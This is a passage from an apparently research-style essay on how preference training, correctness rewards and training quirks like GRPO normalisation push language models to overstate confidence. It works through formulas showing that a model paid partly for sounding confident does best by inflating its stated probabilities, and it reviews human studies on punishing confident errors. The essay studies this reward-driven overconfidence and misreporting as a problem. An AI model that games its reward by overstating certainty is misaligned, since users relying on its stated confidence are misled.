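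Most of the later research measures token probabilities or repeated answers instead of stated numbers, and it often finds larger effects. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, each in a pre-trained and a post-trained version. It classed a wrong answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The pre-trained versions gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training.

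The change in accuracy affects ECE in the opposite direction here from Leng and colleagues' results. All five post-trained models were 8 to 11 points less accurate on these questions, which raises ECE even if confidence doesn't change. But ECE rose by 24 to 36 points, so lower accuracy can account for at most about two fifths of the increase.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format was responsible. Post-trained models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The researchers removed these markers and gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the pre-trained ones. The table shows the number of near-certain wrong answers in each condition.

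| Model | Pre-trained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the models' weights account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for two of the three models. With plain prompts, about half of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and only 15% for Llama-3-8B. The chat format clearly matters, but only because post-training taught the models to respond to it. One possible reason, cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the format presents it as their own than when it comes from the user.

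Asking a post-trained model the same question several times doesn't reliably reveal its confident errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that had produced a near-certain error, the post-trained models repeated the false answer in 68.4% of cases. A method that detects errors from disagreement among repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.78 on pre-trained models and 0.51 on post-trained ones, where 0.5 is chance level.

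This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the post-trained models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured one model, Llama-3.1-8B, after each stage of its post-training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's uncertainty over possible answers. Preference training then increased its confidence in its top answer relative to the alternatives, which made it nearly certain of some wrong answers.

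Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pre-trained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than both the pre-trained version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

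Their explanation depends on the fact that models learn to predict text by minimizing a logarithmic penalty, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a pre-trained model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, its expected penalty is 0.696. Shifting 10 points of probability to the other answer would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should make an improvement this simple, provided the model can predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty. Preference training doesn't, so nothing in it corrects a model that gives its most common answer too often. The theory also predicts miscalibration when models reason at length before answering, since they often can't predict where the reasoning will lead. In the experiments, pre-trained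 models that reasoned through math problems were underconfident.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe how preference training can cause "preference collapse," in which the trained model favors the preferred answer more strongly than the raters did. The earlier example of the bill shows how this can happen. There, 65 raters in 100 chose the 80% version, so its reward was about 0.62 higher than that of the 60% version. If the starting model is equally likely to write either version, the model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model writes the 80% version e^(0.62/β) times as often as the 60% version. With β = 1, that matches the raters' 65 to 35. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 490 to 1, so the model almost always chooses the 80% version over the 60% version.

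Xiao and colleagues argue that the same collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it's right. They reversed much of the damage by fine-tuning preference-trained models on questions with known answers. A version of the method groups questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and adds a penalty that pulls confidence toward that accuracy. ECE, which had ranged from 14.22% to 20.10%, fell to between 2.39% and 6.51%. This suggests that preference training had left the knowledge needed for good calibration largely intact. However, there is a limit to how accurate a perfectly calibrated model can be, and fine-tuning that raises accuracy above that limit must leave some calibration error. The experiments also measured option probabilities, so they don't show that the confidence a model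 states in its answers would improve as well.

### Rewards for correctness alone

Preference collapse needs only a reward that favors one answer over another, and a reward for correct answers does that too. Suppose the evidence gives the bill a 60% chance, and the model earns 1 point for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. If it writes "will pass" with probability s, its expected reward is

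0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s.

This is 0.52 when s is 60% and 0.60 when s is 100%. The reward pushes the model toward always writing "will pass", even without raters who prefer assertive answers. A plot of token probabilities would then show 40 points of overconfidence.

A correctness reward neither favors high stated confidence nor corrects it. If the model writes "will pass", its expected reward is 0.6 whether it adds a confidence of 60%, 80% or 99%. Damani and colleagues point out that such a reward encourages guessing, and that reasoning models trained this way tend to be worse calibrated than the models they started from. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* makes a similar point about benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On a question with four options, a blind guess therefore scores 0.25 points more on average than admitting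 ignorance.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training on correctness makes models overconfident in wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence scores such a model gave its code clustered on the same few values whether the code was right or wrong.

Two studies compared training methods directly. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples per task, using either supervised fine-tuning or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised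 fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. Both teams measured token probabilities. For open-ended questions, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

| Study | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA | Starting model | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| | Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| | GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, average of seven tests | Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 |
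| | Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| | GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| | DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

Neither GRPO nor DPO increased ECE here, and both groups attribute the decreases mainly to higher accuracy, as in Leng and colleagues' results. Yaldiz and colleagues found that confidence still clustered near 100% after GRPO. Xie and colleagues started with a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows that more of it didn't repair the calibration but can't show whether it caused the original damage. AUROC barely changed with GRPO (0.806 to 0.809), fell to 0.785 with DPO and rose to 0.879 with supervised fine-tuning.

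Supervised fine-tuning has a large advantage in both studies, though Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison isn't entirely fair because their supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Writing out the reasoning inflates the probability of the final answer, as described earlier, and Yaldiz and colleagues argue that this leaves GRPO with no well-calibrated answers to reinforce. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) likewise finds that a model's confidence can be useful before it starts reasoning and unreliable afterwards.

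Xie and colleagues also let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. The supervised version's rate rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could choose how cautious to make it.

### How much is due to raters' taste

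Rewarding correct answers also sharpens token probabilities, so the GPT-4 plot and most later studies of open models can't show that raters' preference for assertive answers made calibration worse. Huang and colleagues trace wrong answers given with near certainty to preference training, but even these errors could come from its tendency to exaggerate any preference, including those unrelated to confidence.

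Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, deliberately tried to damage a model's calibration. Qwen3-8B received 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and could receive up to 0.5 points more for language that expressed certainty. After 750 training steps, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the starting model. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the "collapse" in the title describes where the trend might lead rather than an observed result.

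This null result is weak evidence that a reward for assertive language is harmless. The training was short, the model tended to resist the planted answers, and hedging earned 0.2 points. Most importantly, the reward applied to the model's wording, while the test measured the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, and these two kinds of confidence can change independently.

Leng and colleagues' runs with confidence requests are better evidence because the preference-trained reward model scored stated confidence numbers, which the test also measured. They also allow a rough estimate of how much of the calibration error came from preference training. After that training, Llama3-8B had 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.222 on CommonsenseQA. If its average confidence had stayed at the 92.6% it had after supervised fine-tuning, ECE would have been about 0.151. The remaining 0.071, about a third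 of the final error, came from the extra confidence the model gained during preference training. For Mistral-7B, the same calculation gives less than a tenth.

By these figures, most of the overconfidence in stated numbers was there before preference training began. Some of it may still reflect human taste, since supervised fine-tuning teaches models to imitate written answers that people may have chosen partly for their assertive tone. The estimate of how much raters' taste adds could also be too high, because Leng and colleagues didn't train a model with the same confidence requests and a reward only for correct answers. Without that comparison, some of the increase might have happened under any reward. Running it would take fairly little compute, and we would learn more about raters' taste from it than from another plot of token probabilities.

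### Stated confidence in recent frontier models

The models in these experiments are small, and large commercial models have had much more elaborate training. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) measured the stated confidence of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest. For comparison, always stating 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. In each generation and model family, the larger model did better than the smaller one.

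Newer models didn't always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score in the study, 0.367, behind models from Google's previous generation. Brier scores combine calibration with accuracy and with how well a model separates easy questions from hard ones, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less overconfident.

The strongest models were underconfident on questions whose answers they couldn't have learned. They usually gave a confidence of 25%, the benchmark's value for "I don't know", but their answers were right considerably more often than that. Extensive post-training therefore doesn't always lead to overconfidence, at least when the format includes an explicit way to express ignorance. The role of preference ratings remains unknown because the companies don't release the pre-trained versions of these models, so outsiders can't repeat the before-and-after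 comparison.

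## What a model paid by both signals will say

When a preference reward favors confidence, a model that also receives a calibration reward earns the most by overstating its confidence, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose the reward for each claim is

reward = −λ(q − a)² + kq.

The first term is the negative Brier score multiplied by the calibration weight λ. The second is the part of the preference reward that depends on stated confidence. The confidence slope k is how much the preference reward rises when stated confidence goes from 0 to 1 and the rest of the answer stays the same. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a bias that raters share becomes a tilt in the learned reward, and k measures the tilt toward higher stated confidence.

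A reward that doesn't depend on the stated confidence, such as a correctness reward, can't affect which stated confidence earns the most. Damani and colleagues rely on this when they prove that honest confidence remains optimal after they add a correctness reward to the Brier score.

### The best number under the Brier score

The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

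−λp(1 − p) − λ(q − p)² + kq.

Its slope with respect to q is k − 2λ(q − p). At the honest number, where q equals p, the slope is k, so the model gains by stating slightly more. The slope falls as q rises and reaches zero at

q = p + k/(2λ).

If this comes to more than 1, the model does best by stating 100%.

With λ = 1, the weight Damani and colleagues used, and k = 0.4, the overstatement is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2, so a model whose claim about the bill has a true chance of 60% does best by stating 80%. Stating the true 60% gives an average reward of −0.24 + 0.24 = 0, stating 80% gives −0.28 + 0.32 = 0.04, and stating 100% gives −0.40 + 0.40 = 0. By stating 80% instead of 60%, the model loses 0.04 of calibration reward, the square of the overstatement, and gains 0.08 of preference reward. Whenever the best number to state is below 100%, the preference gain is twice the calibration loss, for any k and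 λ.

With these weights, the model states 100% for every claim whose true chance is 80% or more. Below 80%, it overstates each chance by 20 points, so a reader who knew this could subtract 20 points and recover the true chance. But bills with true chances of 80%, 90% and 99% are all stated as 100%, and no correction can recover the differences. For claims below 80%, ECE would be 0.20, which would reveal the overstatement. AUROC on those claims would not change, because adding 20 points to every number preserves their order.

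A slope of 0.4 represents a very weak preference for confidence. It gives the 80% version of the argument a lead of 0.08 over the 60% version, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means that 52 raters in 100 prefer it. In the earlier example, 65 in 100 preferred it, which corresponds to a lead of 0.62 and a k of about 3.1. If developers added such a reward at full strength with λ = 1, the model would do best by stating every claim as certain. They would need a λ of about 7.7 to limit the overstatement to 20 points.

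### The logarithmic score

With the logarithmic score, the expected reward is

λ[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] + kq.

Setting the slope to zero gives

q − p = (k/λ)q(1 − q).

For the bill, with k = 0.4 and λ = 1, the solution is about 69%. The model outputs 100% only when the true chance is 100%, because the right side of the formula is zero when q = 1. Even if k were four times λ, the model would output 91% for the 60% claim. Under the Brier score, the same ratio would make it output 100% for every claim.

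The table gives the best stated confidence when k = 0.4.

| True chance | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 2 | Logarithmic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 69% |
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

At equal weight, the logarithmic score pulls a misstated probability back toward the truth at least twice as strongly as the Brier score. Tan and colleagues show that for any proper rule of this kind, the slope of the expected reward is (q − p)h(q), where h(q) is −2 for the Brier score and −1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic score. The strength of the pull is the magnitude of h, which is at least 4 for the logarithmic score because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4.

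This difference in scale explains most of the gap for the 60% claim, as the similar results for the Brier score with λ = 2 show. Near certainty, the shape of the rule also matters. At a stated confidence of 95%, the logarithmic pull has grown to about 21, while the Brier pull is still 2. A developer who switches rules but keeps the same λ therefore also changes the balance between calibration and preference.

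### Why a bonus for confidence distorts any proper rule

Suppose a right answer pays f(q) and a wrong one pays g(q), where both are smooth functions of stated confidence. The expected reward is pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q). If honesty is to be best whatever the true chance, the slope must be zero at q = p for every p between 0 and 1:

pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0.

Since this holds for every p, we can write q in its place and rearrange:

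f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q.

Tan and colleagues prove the condition this way and credit related results to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Schervish in 1989. They also show that if f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, the condition is enough to make honesty optimal. For the Brier score, both sides equal −2.

Now add the same term, u(q), to the payment for right and wrong answers. The slope at the honest number was zero, and it becomes

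pu′(p) + (1 − p)u′(p) = u′(p).

Reporting the true chance is therefore always best only if u′ is zero everywhere, so u must be constant. A rater who judges the bill argument in March can't make the rating depend on the outcome. If the rating rises with the stated number in the same way for every claim, it distorts the model's report, whichever proper rule the developers chose.

A larger λ makes the distortion smaller. With k = 0.4, the model states the 60% claim at 62% when λ = 10 and at 60.2% when λ = 100. The stated figure never quite reaches 60%, because a very slight overstatement barely reduces the calibration reward. If the model can state only whole percentages, the distortion disappears in practice once k/(2λ) is below half a point, which here requires a λ above 40. A λ that large may be unusable, because λ must also stay low enough to keep answers accurate.

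Raising λ helps only if the calibration reward is proper. Sahoo proposes adding λ times a penalty to the preference reward, where the penalty is the absolute gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome. This penalty favors certainty about the bill even without a preference reward. With the preference reward, the slope of the expected reward is λ(2p − 1) + k, so with λ = 1 and k = 0.4, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating as certain every claim with a true chance above 30%. It would state the 60% claim as certain whatever the value of λ.

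### Payments that depend on the outcome

A term that differs by outcome can leave honesty intact. Suppose the preference reward adds u₁(q) when the claim is right and u₀(q) when it is wrong. The slope at the honest number stays at zero if

qu₁′(q) + (1 − q)u₀′(q) = 0.

The marginal loss when wrong must therefore be q/(1 − q) times the marginal gain when right. This ratio is 1.5 at a stated confidence of 60%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. An honest 90% claim is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so each loss has to cancel nine gains. A fixed ratio wouldn't work, because if raters always took off nine times as much for a wrong answer as they added for a right one, a model that is 60% confident would do better by understating its confidence.

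*A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) shows how much freedom this leaves. Any payment for right answers that never falls as confidence rises can form a proper rule with some payment for wrong answers. Raters could therefore like confidence in right answers as much as they please, provided they marked down confident errors by the matching amount. If right answers earn kq, the matching payment for wrong ones is

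k(q + ln(1 − q)).

With k = 0.4, this is −0.13 at 60%, −0.32 at 80% and −1.45 at 99%.

Tan and colleagues used this pair of rewards, with k = 1, to train a 3-billion-parameter model, which ended up well calibrated on math problems. The pair amounts to a bonus of q whatever the outcome, plus a penalty of ln(1 − q) when the answer is wrong. The penalty alone would lead the model to state 0% every time, but with the bonus added, the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. So a developer can offset a bonus for confidence by designing the rest of the reward to account for it. Whether people who know the outcome come anywhere near the nine-to-one ratio is an empirical question.

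### Experts with a stake in the advice

Human advisers can have a similar conflict of interest. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a decision maker who pays an expert by a scoring rule and then acts on the forecast, while the expert benefits more from some decisions than from others. In one example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or a private banquet hall asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

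Boutilier proves that the expert does best by being honest if and only if the payment equals a proper score minus the expert's private benefit from the decision. For the language model, the benefit is kq, so the developers would give a reward of −λ(q − a)² − kq, and the preference reward would cancel the last term. This requires them to know k. If k is 0.4 and λ is 1, the model still overstates by 5 points when they subtract 0.3q, and understates by 5 points when they subtract 0.5q.

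When the decision maker knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, Boutilier shows that subtracting, say, the midpoint limits what the expert can gain from misreporting to δ. Under the Brier score, a misstatement reduces the expert's expected reward by λ(q − p)², so the best report can't be more than √(δ/λ) from the truth. With λ = 1, a range of 0.04 allows a misstatement of up to 20 percentage points, and a range of 0.01 allows up to 10. Halving the worst-case misstatement therefore requires a range one quarter as wide.

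Boutilier also points out that a misreport harms the decision maker only if it changes the decision, so the scoring rule needs to be steep only near the probabilities where decisions change. If a company starts preparing for the new law once its chance exceeds 70%, a model that reports 80% instead of 60% would make it prepare too early, but reporting 40% instead of 20% would not affect its decision. This helps less with a general-purpose assistant, whose many users act at different thresholds.

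The crowding of claims at 100% has a parallel in economics too. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who wants to seem a higher type than he is and faces a penalty that grows at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. Nearly every sender exaggerates. Low types can still reveal themselves by sending different messages, but high types run out of room to exaggerate and crowd together at the top. As the penalty for lying increases, reports approach the truth. *Truth and Deception* (2026) likewise finds that higher penalties for lying reduce the sender's bias.

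*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) removes the upper limit on what the sender can claim. Sophisticated listeners can then work out the truth from the inflated message, while naive ones believe it and are wrong. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so even a sophisticated reader can't recover the true chance from a statement of 100%. A reward model that gives a reward of kq resembles the naive listeners, since it doesn't correct the stated number for inflation.

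In Kartik's model, the sender exaggerates partly because listeners expect it and discount what they hear. Users of a language model that overstates its confidence could learn to discount it too. If developers then fixed the reward without telling users, those still subtracting 20 points would read a well-calibrated 60% as 40%.

Some experts have a stake in the event they are asked about. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows that such stakes can affect the probabilities that experts report, and Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, work out the resulting biases for people who dislike risk. A correctness reward gives a model this kind of stake, because the model gets more reward if its claim is right. The stake causes no distortion in the formulas above because they assume that training maximizes average reward, regardless of risk.

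### Where a trained model may depart from the formula

The formulas give the number that earns the most reward, but training may not reach it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models with the logarithmic score and no preference reward. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers to the same question. On simulated questions, this division led the model to state 99% whenever the true chance was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. ECE was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for PPO and for GRPO without the division. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene experiments, ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other two methods.

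The division causes overconfidence because, once a model mostly states numbers above 50%, its rewards vary more when the claim proves wrong than when it proves right. Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the penalty for confident errors. If the spread is twice as large after a wrong outcome, training treats a 60% claim as if its chance were

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 75%.

The model's numbers then rise, which makes the spreads more unequal and pushes the numbers up further. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the analysis to forecasts with more than two outcomes and shows that the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Developers who find overconfidence after training with both rewards should rule out this cause before blaming the raters.

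Other features of training keep a model from adjusting its stated confidence far enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model learns only from confidence values it produces during training. If it always states 90% or 95%, it gets no feedback on how 60% would have been rewarded.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect. Suppose the model at first states about 90% for the bill, with a bell-shaped spread whose standard deviation is 5 points. With λ = 1, k = 0.4 and a drift penalty β of 0.1, the number that earns the most reward is 80%. But the model that best balances the reward against the penalty states an average of

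(400 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.80) ÷ 420 = 89.5%,

where 400 is 1/0.05² and 20 is 2λ/β. The starting model's habits count for twenty times as much as the combined reward.

Experiments without any preference reward confirm that training can stop short of the optimum. Tan and colleagues compared several reward schemes that all make honesty optimal but differ in whether they punish small overstatements or small understatements more. The choice of scheme wouldn't matter if training always reached the optimum, but schemes more lenient toward overstatement tended to produce more confident models. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with a calibration reward had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of questions used in training and an average of 0.21 on six other question sets, so its calibration error on unfamiliar questions was already about as large as the 20-point overstatement in the bill example.

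The formulas also assume that the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when it can, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. Suppose a widely read forecast q sways some legislators, so that the bill's chance of passing is 0.5 + 0.2q. A forecast of 62.5% would be accurate, but a forecast of about 67% gets the best expected Brier score, even though the bill's chance is then about 63%. This can't happen in training on questions that have already resolved.

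Raters' taste may not follow a straight line either. For any smooth taste u(q), the Brier formula becomes q = p + u′(q)/(2λ), so the overstatement depends on the slope of u at the stated probability. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' data didn't prefer emphatic answers to plain ones, so the slope may flatten near the top. If the slope were 0.4 up to 90% and zero above, then with λ = 1 the model would state 90% for every claim with a true chance between 70% and 90%, and would state the true chance for claims above 90%.

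Raters might also have a particular number in mind. Boutilier, in the conference version of *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that Hanson and Oprea gave a manipulator in a prediction market a payoff that was quadratic in the final forecast. If the preference reward is −b(q − r)², where r is the number that raters like best, the model does best by stating a weighted average:

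q = (λp + br)/(λ + b).

If the two signals have equal weight and raters' favorite number is 90%, the model would state the 60% claim at 75% and a certain one at 95%, so the raters' preference can cause understatement as well as overstatement. Their favorite number could also vary with the evidence. If raters could judge from the page about committee votes that the bill had a 60% chance, they would favor 60%, and their ratings would push the model toward the same number as the calibration reward, months before anyone knew the outcome.

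## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

Human ratings leave a model's stated confidence honest only if raters penalize confident errors heavily enough. Raters can penalize an error in the bill argument if they read it in January, after the deadline, but not in March, when the outcome is still unknown. In experiments, people who learned the outcome punished confident errors fairly heavily. Those who didn't learn it, or had to pay to learn it, punished them much less and often favored the confident source.

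### When raters catch only some errors

A small model shows how much depends on catching errors. It is an illustration, not a description of real raters. Suppose a rater adds kq to the reward unless they catch an error, and subtracts kq if they do. Let c be the chance that the rater catches the error in a wrong claim, and assume that the rater never flags a right claim by mistake. A right claim then earns kq, and a wrong claim earns on average

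(1 − c)kq − ckq = (1 − 2c)kq.

If c is below one half, this amount is positive and rises with q, so even a claim that is sure to be wrong earns more when it sounds certain.

A claim with true chance p earns on average

kq[p + (1 − p)(1 − 2c)] = kq[1 − 2c(1 − p)].

With a Brier reward of weight λ added, the best number to state is

q = p + k[1 − 2c(1 − p)]/(2λ),

limited to the range from 0% to 100%. The table uses k = 0.4 and λ = 1.

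| True chance | Rater catches no errors | Rater catches half | Rater catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| 60% | 80% | 72% | 64% |
| 80% | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rater who catches every error reduces the overstatement for the bill from 20 points to 4, but doesn't make the model honest. The rater subtracts as much for a wrong claim as they add for a right one, while honesty requires the penalty to be 1.5 times the reward at 60% confidence and 9 times at 90%. This pushes the model's stated confidence toward the extremes, up for claims above 50% and down for claims below it.

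Missed errors also mean that the errors a rater does catch must cost more. If a caught error loses m times as much per point of confidence as a right claim earns, honesty requires

m = [q/(1 − q) + 1 − c]/c.

For a rater who catches half of all errors, the penalty m must be 4 at a stated confidence of 60% and 19 at 90%. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported factual errors in assertive answers about one eleventh as often as the researchers did. If all of those reports were correct, the share of errors caught, c, was about 0.09, and m would have to be about 27 at 60% and 111 at 90%. Nobody rates that harshly, so raters who rarely catch errors can't keep a model honest by penalizing the few they find.

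### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied how people react when a confident source makes a mistake. In the first experiment, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a theft. When the testimony contained no error, students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than an uncertain one. In the other versions, the witness said the thief had left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did, and students found the sure witness less credible than the uncertain one.

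In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, the participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants favored the cautious one.

The mistake in the second experiment was unrelated to the accident, yet it damaged the witness's credibility about everything else. Raters who react this way to a page about the bill might penalize a confident mistake about the date of a committee vote, which they can look up in March, without penalizing the 80% forecast at the end. A model could respond by hedging the dates and leaving the forecast unchanged.

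MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, concluded that credibility depends on whether sources had good reason to believe what they said. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) repeated one of their experiments online with 108 people (the original had 105) and added a new experiment with 109. Participants read statements from a confident witness and a cautious witness who identified the same car passenger. They rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 three times, as they learned more.

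| What participants knew | Confident witness | Cautious witness | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Second experiment: testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
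| Neither could have seen the passenger's face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values favor the confident witness, the effect size was 0.53 before the error came out and −0.85 afterwards. The cautious witness's average rating rose slightly after he was shown to be wrong.

In the last row of each experiment, people judged confidence against the evidence. They forgave a confident mistake that almost anyone would have made, and marked down a confident witness who was right by luck. In the first experiment, the story about the twin turned the confident witness's deficit of 1.43 points into a statistically insignificant lead of 0.13. Such judgments are useful for training, because a single outcome reveals little about whether 80% was the right number, and a rater who can assess the evidence may know more. But the participants learned about the twin and the blocked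 view from the researchers, whereas a language model writes its own account of the evidence. If raters forgave every error that came with a convincing argument, a model could escape the penalty by arguing well.

### Advisers whose accuracy costs something to check

The witnesses expressed confidence in words, whereas Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) used numbers in *Cheap talk and credibility*, which makes their experiments closer to the bill example. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with prizes for accuracy. A fictional adviser named a ten-pound range and stated a confidence that averaged either 95% or 30%. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants saw the true weight after each photograph and rated the adviser's credibility at the end.

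A second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. Some participants learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some never learned it, and some could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. The table shows credibility ratings from the participants who got free feedback.

| Study | Adviser's record | 95% confident | 30% confident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
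| First | Right | 4.00 | 3.67 | +0.33 |
| First | Wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 | −0.61 |
| Second | Right | 4.41 | 4.27 | +0.14 |
| Second | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 | −0.59 |

Without feedback, participants rated the confident advisers higher (3.54 against 3.20), and whether the advice was right made no significant difference. Raters who judge an answer before the outcome is known also lack this feedback.

When feedback cost a ticket, 44% of participants bought it at least once. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five from a cautious adviser and 0.63 times from a confident one, so confidence reduced checking by more than half. If these purchase rates, 32% and 13%, were the chances of catching an error, a wrong claim in the illustration would earn 0.11k at a stated confidence of 30% and 0.71k at 95%. If the chance of detection were 32% for both, the 95% claim would earn only 0.35k. A confident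 error gains both because raters like confidence and because they check less closely.

Participants' ratings of advisers also differed from how much they followed the advice. Sah and colleagues measured how far participants moved their estimates toward the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. In the first study, participants moved further for accurate advisers than for inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), but an adviser's confidence had no significant effect, even when the adviser was repeatedly wrong. Participants criticized overconfident advisers in their ratings but did not clearly follow them less than cautious advisers with the same record. A developer who rewards a model when users act on its advice might therefore miss the penalty for overconfidence that the same users would give in a rating.

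### Whether the punishment is large enough

The honesty condition applies to small changes in stated confidence, but these experiments compared only two levels, so they allow only a rougher test. Under any proper scoring rule, the loss from stating 95% instead of 30% on a wrong claim must be between 0.43 and 19 times the gain on a right one. These limits are the values of q/(1 − q) at q = 0.30 and q = 0.95. For the Brier score, the ratio is 1.67.

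In Sah and colleagues' first study, the loss was 0.61 and the gain 0.33, a ratio of about 1.8. An adviser who cares only about these ratings should therefore state 95% rather than 30% when the true chance is above 65%. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 62.5%. The second study gives a ratio of 4.2 and a threshold of 81%, but the ratio is very uncertain because the gain of 0.14 wasn't statistically significant. For the witnesses in *Speaker trustworthiness*, the loss was 1.43 and the gain 0.69, a ratio of 2.1. So people who knew the outcome punished unjustified confidence about as much as the Brier score would, or somewhat more.

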